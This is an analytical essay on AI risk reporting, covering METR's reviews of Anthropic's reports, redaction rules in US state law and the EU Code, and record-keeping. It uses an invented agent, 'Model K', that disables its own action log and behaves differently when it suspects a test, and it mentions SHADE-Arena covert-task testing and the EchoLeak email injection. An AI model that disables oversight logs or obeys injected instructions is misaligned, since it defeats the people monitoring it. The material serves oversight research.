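The threshold is an unusually precise example of a finding that would change a conclusion. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible cause. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better methods combined, so double the rate means a gain of about 81-fold, or two normal years' progress in one. A reviewer with the right data could check whether this has happened. The word "expect" weakens the test, though, because Anthropic can also meet the threshold based on its own forecast.

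Developers need to report test results both without safeguards, to measure how much harm the model could do if someone got round them, and with safeguards, to measure whether they work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most companies published only one of the two. They illustrated the problem with four models, all long since replaced by newer ones. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they measured each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

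OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but scored only 45% on knowledge, so the compliance rates alone would not have shown that anyone who got past o1's refusals would have a much more knowledgeable assistant than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

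### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research was an early indicator for other fields. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

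METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains that the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. In its summary, Anthropic said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

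Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, which were not public. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees could have chosen it even if they put the chance at 40%, which would hardly support a conclusion of very low risk. The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

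Five of the 16 employees had at first given a different answer. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they meant, and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and not with anyone who might have underrated the model, the follow-up could only move the result toward lower risk.

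Anthropic then disclosed to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different", and it had counted the missing answer as a negative. METR corrected the result to 15 participants who put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one who did not directly answer. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

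METR could not have found this error from the risk report alone, because the sentence about the participants looked complete. The system card for Opus 4.6 was more specific. It mentioned the five other answers and the follow-up, but not that one answer was still missing. Anthropic revealed that only when it described the individual follow-ups. If it had told METR only that an internal survey supported its conclusion, METR would have had no count to correct. The survey questions also exposed a smaller overstatement, because they specified "modest" improvements to scaffolding and the risk report had left out "modest".

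The miscount did not decide METR's view of the argument, which had larger gaps:

- AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic's argument did not rule this out.
- Anthropic gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence.
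- In METR's experience from running controlled trials, people judge AI's effect on their own work poorly.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the model had been on the market for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shared private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. If METR had had to rely on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

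For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either a "<1% chance" option or a free choice of percentage. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on research. This advice was timely because Anthropic's case was an argument from means, which Delaney and colleagues expect to be the first kind to stop working. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but still considered the risk low.

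### One concern written three ways

The company, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented. A developer finds that a coding agent sometimes switches off the log of its own actions. Its vaguest disclosure might read:

> During internal testing, one of our models occasionally interfered with oversight. We have added safeguards and consider the risk low.

A reviewer could only ask for more detail. "Occasionally" could mean one run in ten or one in ten thousand, so no later discovery could contradict the statement. If something went wrong a year later, the company could still cite the statement as a warning.

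> In October 2026 we tested Model K, a coding agent that our researchers use. In 3% of runs it switched off the log of its own actions. We have since made the log harder to switch off, and we consider the risk low.

With this disclosure, a reviewer knows what to look for, can test other models for the same behaviour, and can connect a later incident to the warning. But the 3% might be 3 runs in 100, which would fit a true rate from about 1% to 8.5%. The disclosure also gives no evidence that the new safeguard works.

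> We tested version 3 of Model K from 5 to 9 October 2026, and our researchers have used the same version since 12 October. With all safeguards off, the model attempted 40 coding tasks ten times each. It could edit the logging settings, and its instructions did not mention them. In 12 of the 400 runs (3%, 95% confidence interval 1.7% to 5.2%), it switched off the log of its own actions. Nine of the 12 came from three tasks in which logging slowed the work. In 31 runs it wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it left the log on in all 31. We then locked the settings, added a monitor and repeated the 400 runs. The model tried to switch off the log in 11 runs and never succeeded. The monitor caught 9 of the 11 attempts. We consider the risk from our current internal use low, but we tested only coding tasks, and we do not know whether the model does this to save time or to avoid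 monitoring. We would stop calling the risk low if, with the safeguards on, the model could switch off the log in more than one run in 1,000.

With this version a reviewer could repeat the test, or recalculate the results without the 31 runs in which the agent suspected a test, which gives 12 in 369, or 3.3%. The reviewer could also see that the rate varied widely between tasks. The agent switched off logging in 9 of 30 runs (30%) on the three tasks where logging slowed the work, and in 3 of 370 runs (0.8%) on the other 37 tasks. The rate in actual use therefore depends on how often researchers give the agent tasks that logging slows, which the company should be able to find out from its records.

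The reviewer could also reject the conclusion by the company's own standard. Zero successes in 400 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, more than seven times the limit of one in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a success. The risk may well be low, but the company has not shown that it is. METR reached much the same verdict on the February report.

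### Risk reports or safety cases

The invented company sets out to show that its model is safe, as Delaney and colleagues recommend. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research instead wants a company to compile a report of all the significant evidence it has about current and near-future risk, favourable or not. This would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees about the risks they see, and cases where there is too little evidence to rule out a danger. The report would not need to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

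Redwood's main objection to safety cases is that researchers assigned to argue that a model is safe will tend to think like advocates. The pressure to do so is worse if everyone expects the company to go ahead whether or not the argument succeeds. Redwood also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases about the dangers it worries about most, so outsiders will need the underlying evidence anyway.

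One reply is that a developer should have to show its model is safe before proceeding, and a document that merely collects evidence does not require this. The developer also controls what evidence exists. If it looks for little evidence of danger and finds little, readers may conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, when they should conclude that the developer has not shown the model is safe.

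Redwood agrees that the burden should fall on developers. But it expects that emphasizing safety cases will produce bad ones, and it doubts that a bad safety case would alarm anyone enough to prompt strong action. The February report gives this prediction some support. METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate after Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so a reviewer's objection does not by itself force the company to act.

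However, METR could identify the gap between speeding up research and fully automating it only because Anthropic had committed to an argument. From the survey results alone, METR could have found the miscount but not the faulty step in the reasoning. Redwood suggests that developers might include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise, which seems better than either document alone. Anthropic's reports are already close to this, since they present evidence and must reach a conclusion.

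### The case against more detail

Detailed reports are expensive. Charnock and colleagues note that the more complex tests of AI agents take a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. They suggest reporting scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer reuse recent results and write a short report when little has changed. Savings like these are reasonable for routine filings but harder to defend when the company's conclusion depends on the missing test, as in the example, where 3,000 runs would cost more than seven times as much as 400.

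Numbers can also look more reliable than they are. The interval of 1.7% to 5.2% covers only random variation across 400 runs. It doesn't account for the possibility that the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test but doesn't write that down, which may be a much larger source of error. METR's advice on surveys has a similar weakness. A "<1% chance" option would reveal more about what employees believe, but if they judge AI's effects badly, as METR suspects, their more precise answers could still be wrong. These problems are a good reason to publish the doubts beside the numbers, but a weaker reason to withhold the numbers, because replacing them with a word like "low" would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

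The most serious objection, which Kolt and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, is that a duty to disclose test results could discourage testing. If a company reports that 12 of its 400 test runs were troubling, critics can quote that figure, but they have no such figure for a competitor that never ran the test. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey in such detail because Anthropic had conducted it and shared the questions. Redwood warns that its own proposal carries the same risk, since greater transparency could lead a company to avoid looking for problems.

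Requiring developers to explain what they left out helps a little, since the competitor would have to say it had not run the test. A list of tests that every developer must run would help more. The American laws don't come close to requiring one. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no minimum standard even for a company's own safety framework.

Publishing some details could also do harm. When METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic withheld much of the explanation. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that publishing the causes would have shown competitors how to go faster, and so increased the risks that worried METR.

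## What may be redacted, and how to show it

Laws and company policies accept several reasons for a redaction, the removal of information from a document before it goes to a wider audience. One is that competitors could use the information, which is the reason Sam McCandlish gave for withholding the causes of Anthropic's acceleration. The rules also require developers to tell readers that they have removed something. But the developer decides what falls under each reason, so it matters whether someone who has read the full text can say publicly that a cut removed something important.

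### Accepted grounds

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish, such as its safety framework and transparency reports, where one of the law's grounds makes this necessary. New York and Illinois modelled their acts on California's, and a developer will probably publish one redacted document for all three states. Anthropic's policy sets separate rules for its risk reports.

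| | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Business information | Trade secrets | Trade secrets, technical details of models and training, "other confidential business information" |
| Safety and security | Cybersecurity, public safety, US national security | Information that someone could exploit to cause harm |
| Legal duties | Federal or state law | Legal obligations such as export controls, and contracts with third parties |
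| Privacy | Not a separate ground | Personal privacy of individuals |
| Other grounds | None | Possible, because the list is not exhaustive |
| What readers must learn | The kind of information removed and the reason, as far as that reason allows | That each redaction exists, and if possible a brief justification |

Anthropic's list is the looser of the two. It covers confidential business information, which is a wider category than trade secrets. It also covers contractual obligations, so the company can create a ground for redaction by signing a confidentiality clause. Anthropic commits to disclosing every redaction in the public version and aims to keep redactions to a minimum, but it warns that its justifications will often be "very high-level".

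Neither list includes embarrassment. If a company's model fails a test of its safeguards, competitors could quote the failure rate to customers, but they could not build anything with it. They could copy a recipe for training data, so the recipe is much more clearly a trade secret. A company might still call both the failure rate and the recipe confidential business information.

### Versions for the public, staff and reviewers

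Anthropic prepares several versions of each risk report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final text, staff with ordinary clearance receive a minimally redacted version, and the public version is the most heavily redacted.

In a full external review, Anthropic may redact only what it must to comply with legal prohibitions or maintain its legal rights. For example, it could withhold a passage if sharing it would endanger its right to treat the contents as confidential. Anthropic expects such redactions to be uncommon and will not withhold material from a reviewer merely because it is sensitive or might leak. An outside reviewer can therefore read passages that many Anthropic staff cannot, but must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential.

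This standard applies to the text of the risk report, not everything a reviewer might ask for. When METR investigated Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company declined in a few cases to provide relevant information it considered too sensitive, according to METR's account quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### METR's four questions

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions of their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the full text and the redacted one, and asked it to judge the cuts on four points. Anthropic's policy now puts the same questions to its external reviewers:

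- **Scope.** What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification.** Does the reviewer agree with the stated reasons?
- **Balance.** Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality.** Do any of the cuts bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions relatively small in scope. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this publicly. Without that confirmation, readers would not know whether there were also unmarked redactions.

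Anthropic's later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, each with a footnote. The company attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the version of 3 March 2026, largely accepts these labels but qualifies two. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR could make these small corrections only because it had read the redacted passages.

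METR sided with Anthropic on balance both times. In 2025 it thought publishing the missing details would have had a marginal or even negative effect on transparency or safety. In 2026 it thought disclosing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some information from one passage could have been disclosed with little harm. METR explained little of its reasoning, and could hardly have explained more without describing the passages.

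The most important redactions in the pilot report concerned materiality. Anthropic's case depended partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The evidence for this included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic had redacted both this estimate and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and the final version disclosed that the company had shared this information with METR. METR accepted that the details should stay private. But it could not verify the estimate directly, so the public had to rely on METR's review, which itself depended on Anthropic's figure.

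The materiality question, taken literally, is too narrow because it covers only redactions that bear on a disagreement. If redacted evidence persuades a reviewer to agree with the company, the reviewer could truthfully answer that no redaction was material. METR avoided this problem in 2025 by answering the wider question of whether the redacted content was material to its assessment of the report's claims.

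The four questions also don't cover information that a company never put in the report. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic answered its questions privately, and METR did not examine whether the report should have included those answers. In one answer, Anthropic said that an automated scan for training environments that rewarded power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the environments. A basic human check of the environments it missed largely reassured METR. Another answer was about SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said that its experiments with this test had methodological problems and that the model would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. The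 public knows about both answers only because METR mentioned them in its review.

The four questions were even less useful for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR found no specific redactions to comment on in the section about automated research, although the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the staff survey with the miscounted answer. Anthropic had published only a summary of the survey results, so it had no need to redact the survey questions.

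### Redaction summary statements

Reviewers can include a redaction summary statement, which tells readers whether the published version leaves out anything important to their conclusions. The statement is clean if the reviewers say that nothing important is missing. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, gave a clean one in an online comment about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. He listed the omissions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Because he described what was missing, readers can judge whether it sounds important.

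METR's statement about redactions in its November 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report is more ambiguous. METR wrote that the review describes all redactions that were important to its conclusions. This allows for important redactions as long as the review describes each one, but a hurried reader could take it to mean there were none.

A statement also applies only to the version that the reviewer read. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public version to resemble the second. It promised to update its review if changes in the public text materially affected its opinion. A statement without a date or version number would leave the developer free to make further cuts.

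Even a precise statement depends on what the reviewer considers important. METR wrote that the redacted information about Opus 4.6 did not greatly influence its conclusions. It also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who gave those weeks less weight might have needed the redacted information more, and so might have called it important.

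A reviewer may also have reason to be lenient. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The November 2026 acceleration assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR then submitted a roughly 100-page report to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not already public.

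METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a heavily qualified summary of its redactions. According to the summary, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

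METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid, so it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the entries METR could not discuss: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table below pairs them with the conclusions they seem to bear on. The pairing is approximate because the descriptions are brief.

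| METR's conclusion | Evidence it could publish | Evidence it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | Scores on Anthropic's benchmark index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Key intermediate measures |
| AI causes most of the speedup, perhaps 80% | Broad findings from interviews and surveys; faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
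| METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months | A warning that METR is not confident about this | Details of bottlenecks |
| Progress could accelerate further | Researchers' reports of "signs of life" in autonomous AI research | Details of forecasts |

Readers can dispute the benchmark estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. But readers have much less information about bottlenecks, which will largely determine how dangerous the next year is. METR's understanding of them changed several times as it received more detail. The public has none of that detail, so it has even less reason to be confident than METR.

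Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR also concedes that its report does not achieve transparency of evidence, according to a German translation of the opening (uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

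The value of the hidden evidence is disputed. thezvi takes METR to be implying that it published only the arguments it was allowed to make, and that its full case is stronger. That may be right, but the METR team was not unanimous, and evidence with several plausible readings might persuade an outsider less than it persuaded the people who worked on it for eleven weeks.

**Anthropic's reply.** McCandlish cited the danger of showing other companies how to go faster, and in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he also called the details commercially sensitive. He said he thought Anthropic had got the tradeoff right and that the company was still assessing the pros and cons, and he promised that it would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

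The safety argument is serious, but the same secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially, so outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular redaction. The argument is also stronger for techniques than for measurements. A competitor could copy a method that had doubled the pace of research. It would gain less from learning how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, although it could still use such a figure to infer which line of research is working. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

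A few weeks before METR published its assessment, one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, argued in a personal capacity against relying on this kind of judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims for an auditor to verify. Investors can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing a company's books because accountants work to shared standards. METR had no such standard for measuring acceleration, so its readers lost more when the evidence was removed.

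Anthropic could reduce this loss by showing the evidence to more people who can keep it confidential. thezvi wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. This would be close to the differential disclosure that Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which governments see more than competitors.

Anthropic has since agreed to narrower rights to redact the work of the METR team that it gave employee-level access in October. According to *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the company can require only narrowly defined redactions, such as those covering customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can question the redactions publicly without revealing what they hide. The acceleration assessment was a separate project that had begun well before. The new terms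 would probably make it harder for Anthropic to justify removing all the details of its forecasts, but the listed categories are only examples, and METR has yet to publish a major assessment that would test them.

### How to decide on a redaction

A developer that wants outsiders to trust its redactions could decide on them as follows:

1. Write the full report first, including the conclusions. If the writers leave out sensitive material as they draft, there will be no cut to mark and nothing for a reviewer to question.
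2. For each passage, name the ground and the harm. "Intellectual property" is too vague. "A competitor could copy our data filter" is a reason that a reviewer can assess.
3. Remove as little as possible. A range can often replace an exact figure, and a sentence about what a method does can replace the method.
4. Give the public version to someone who has not read the full one. If this person comes away less worried than the full text warrants, or more certain, restore something or rewrite the conclusion.
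5. Mark the cut where it occurs, with its ground, the kind of information removed and whether any conclusion depends on it.
6. Show the full passage to everyone whom the ground does not exclude. A trade secret is a reason to keep something from competitors, but not from a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement.
7. Ask the reviewer to answer METR's four questions in public, including where it disagrees.
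8. Set a date to reconsider the cut, and keep the full text. Details that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year.

Consider again the invented Model K, which switched off the log of its own actions in 12 of 400 runs. The company could reasonably remove the command that the model used, since an attacker might use it too. Its note could read:

> We removed one sentence here for cybersecurity reasons. It gave the command the model used to switch off the log. Neither the rates nor our risk assessment depends on the sentence, and our external reviewer has read it.

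If the company instead removed the breakdown by task and called it proprietary, the published rate of 3% would still be true. But readers would not learn that the rate was 30% on tasks where logging slowed the work, which is the most worrying part of the result.

### Signs that a redaction hides the concern

Something similar happened with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than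 "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Twice the normal rate of progress is also part of Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, so the omitted doubt was about whether the company had already reached it. The exact estimate may well have been commercially sensitive. But admitting that the true figure might exceed two could not have taught a competitor any technique, and it is hard to see which of Anthropic's grounds for redaction would cover omitting that admission.

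Several signs should make a reviewer suspect that a cut hides the concern itself:

- The public version is more reassuring than the full one.
- The missing information shows how bad the problem is, and nobody could use it to copy a technique or cause harm.
- The company published the good results of a test and removed the bad ones.
- A conclusion is still in the text although its main evidence is gone, and no outsider has seen that evidence.
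- The stated ground does not fit the passage. This can be innocent, as with the mislabelled passage in the Opus 4.6 report.
- The company will not let the reviewer say whether the cut affected its conclusions.

Most of these signs are visible only to people who have both versions. At Anthropic, these people include the 200 or more employees who receive the unredacted report, and they may notice a misleading redaction before any outsider does.

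## Keeping a record that can be reviewed later

People can compare a redacted report with the full version years later only if the company has kept the full version. California, New York and Illinois require developers to keep what they cut from published documents, and the EU's Code of Practice sets longer retention periods for some records. But the state laws don't require developers to keep the test data and logs behind a document, and only a European regulator has an explicit right to demand the full record.

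### What developers must keep

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Who can demand the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text cut from safety frameworks and transparency reports (California, New York, Illinois) | Any frontier developer that makes the cut | Five years | No state body has an explicit right; in Illinois, the company's auditor does from 2028 |
| Audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | Large frontier developers | As long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years | No state body has an explicit right |
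| Model documentation (EU Code) | Signatories | Ten years | AI Office |
| Records of serious incidents (EU Code) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Five years from the incident or the record, whichever is later | AI Office |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from documents they publish to comply with the law. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording, and none of the three specifies when the five years begin. If a company leaves a bad test result out of its first draft, it hasn't redacted the result, so the rule doesn't require the company to keep it. The rule also doesn't cover the assessments behind companies' quarterly summaries on internal use, because companies file those summaries rather than publish them. It covers a voluntary risk report only if the company relies on that report to meet a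 legal duty to publish.

Enforcement is also weak. Neither New York nor Illinois lists failure to keep a record among the violations that carry its main fines. Starting in 2028, the yearly auditor in Illinois will at least check compliance with the record-keeping rule.

New York nearly adopted much stronger rules. A 2025 draft of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, would have required developers to keep their full safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. It would also have required them to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The state could have requested the protocol with only the redactions federal law required.

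Governor Hochul signed a replacement text of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text on the New York State Senate's website contains neither the duty to keep repeatable test records nor the right of the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division to access unredacted protocols. The office that administers the Act could restore some of this by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still describes the right of access because it summarizes the version signed in December 2025.

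Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice keep documentation on each model's technical specifications, data, computing power and energy use for at least ten years and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers to a separate measure for the extra documentation on models with systemic risk. The AI Act also lets the Commission ask a provider for any further information it needs to check compliance.

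### Who can see the full Illinois audit report

No Illinois state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy of the audit report, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's guide to the new act. The act's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, supports this reading, although one clause seems at first to contradict it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can also request access to the report, but only "with redactions" on the same grounds that apply to published documents, so a request gets them little they don't already have. The New York draft had a very similar clause but allowed only the redactions required by federal law, a limit the Illinois clause lacks.

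The Act does not require developers to give the state their unredacted audit reports, though one clause seems to suggest otherwise. That clause exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General, so the legislature evidently expected that the state might hold one. This could happen without a disclosure requirement, since a developer could hand over a report voluntarily or the Attorney General could obtain it as evidence in a lawsuit.

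The auditor has a right to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and to other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor, a private firm hired by the developer, can therefore demand text that the Attorney General cannot. But the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or keep anything, which could leave the developer with the only full set of evidence after the audit. The audit report would help a later reviewer, because it must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor examined.

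The retention period is also unclear. DLA Piper takes it to run for as long as the developer deploys a frontier model, which means indefinitely for a company that stays in business. If it instead runs only while the audited models are deployed, the extra five years would have no obvious starting point for a model used only internally, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties. Keeping every audit report indefinitely would avoid the problem and cost almost nothing.

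### What a later reviewer needs besides the final text

**Dated versions.** All three state laws require a company that changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but they don't require it to keep the old version online. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, every update carries a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. A company can also prove a confidential document's date without showing the document to anyone, by giving an outsider its hash, a short string calculated from the text. If the company later changes even one word, the hash will no longer match.

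A record that can be reviewed later keeps the original alongside the correction. Someone who had only METR's updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report could easily miss that a miscounted survey answer had ever mattered. To check the survey, a reviewer needs the employees' first answers as well as the ones recorded after the follow-up.

If a team disagrees about a risk, the report will usually give only the view that prevailed. The record should include the other view in its author's own words, the reply, and the name of whoever made the decision. A summary by those who prevailed is a poor substitute because it tends to leave out the arguments they found unconvincing. Formal reports by staff to managers or the state raise separate questions about how to protect the people who make them.

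A reviewer cannot recalculate a published rate, such as 3%, without the raw data from individual test runs. The reviewer needs the prompts, outputs and scores from every run, including failed and abandoned ones, because a developer that keeps only the successful runs can make a test appear to have gone better than it did.

### Records of what an agent did

When an AI agent causes harm, even its complete final output may not explain why. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possible causes into three groups: the system, such as its training data or the software around the model; the context, such as a malicious web page; and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They then identify the information an investigator would need to distinguish between these causes. Their framework also covers hazards, which are events that could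 plausibly have led to harm, so a developer can use it for concerns as well as incidents.

They recommend that developers keep the following:

- **Activity logs.** These cover everything that went into and came out of the model and each other component: the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, web pages and other outside material, the model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions. Each entry needs a timestamp, an anonymised user and session identifier, and the version of the model or component.
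- **System documentation.** This includes the architecture, training methods and data, test results and safeguards, with a log of changes for each new version. To reconstruct an incident, investigators may also need the settings used in the run, the surrounding code, and access to the same version of the model.
- **Tool records.** A tool here is anything the agent acts through, such as a browser or a bank account. The developer should record what the agent tried to do with it, what came back, how the agent got access, any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after.

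Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why these records are useful. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the attack but didn't explain why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults would need different repairs. The email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning could help an investigator tell which fault occurred, and records of Microsoft's changes would help them judge whether the repair was adequate.

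The model's written reasoning is probably the least reliable item on the list, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer. A reviewer should check it against the actions and the tool records, which is a good reason to keep all three. For example, a tool record showing that the model deleted a file is hard to dispute.

Developers have to start logging before they know which run will matter. The European Commission's chapter requires records in advance because the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices an incident.

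### Raising an objection in time: a comparison with administrative law

Under US administrative law, someone who challenges a federal agency's decision in court must usually have raised the same objection with the agency while it could still act. In *United States v. L.A. Tucker Truck Lines* (1952), a trucking company objected in court to how the agency had appointed its hearing examiner. The Supreme Court refused to consider the objection because the company had not raised it with the agency.

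The objection must also be specific. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the challengers had commented on an environmental assessment without proposing the alternatives they later accused the agency of ignoring. The Court held that they had forfeited that objection. The Clean Air Act similarly requires objections to be raised with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period.

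Courts often make an exception if the agency considered the issue anyway. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that an agency's decision, or even a dissent from it, can show that the agency had the chance to consider an argument. The Supreme Court declined to apply the rule to certain Social Security claims in *Sims v. Apfel* (2000) and *Carr v. Saul* (2021), partly because those hearings are not adversarial.

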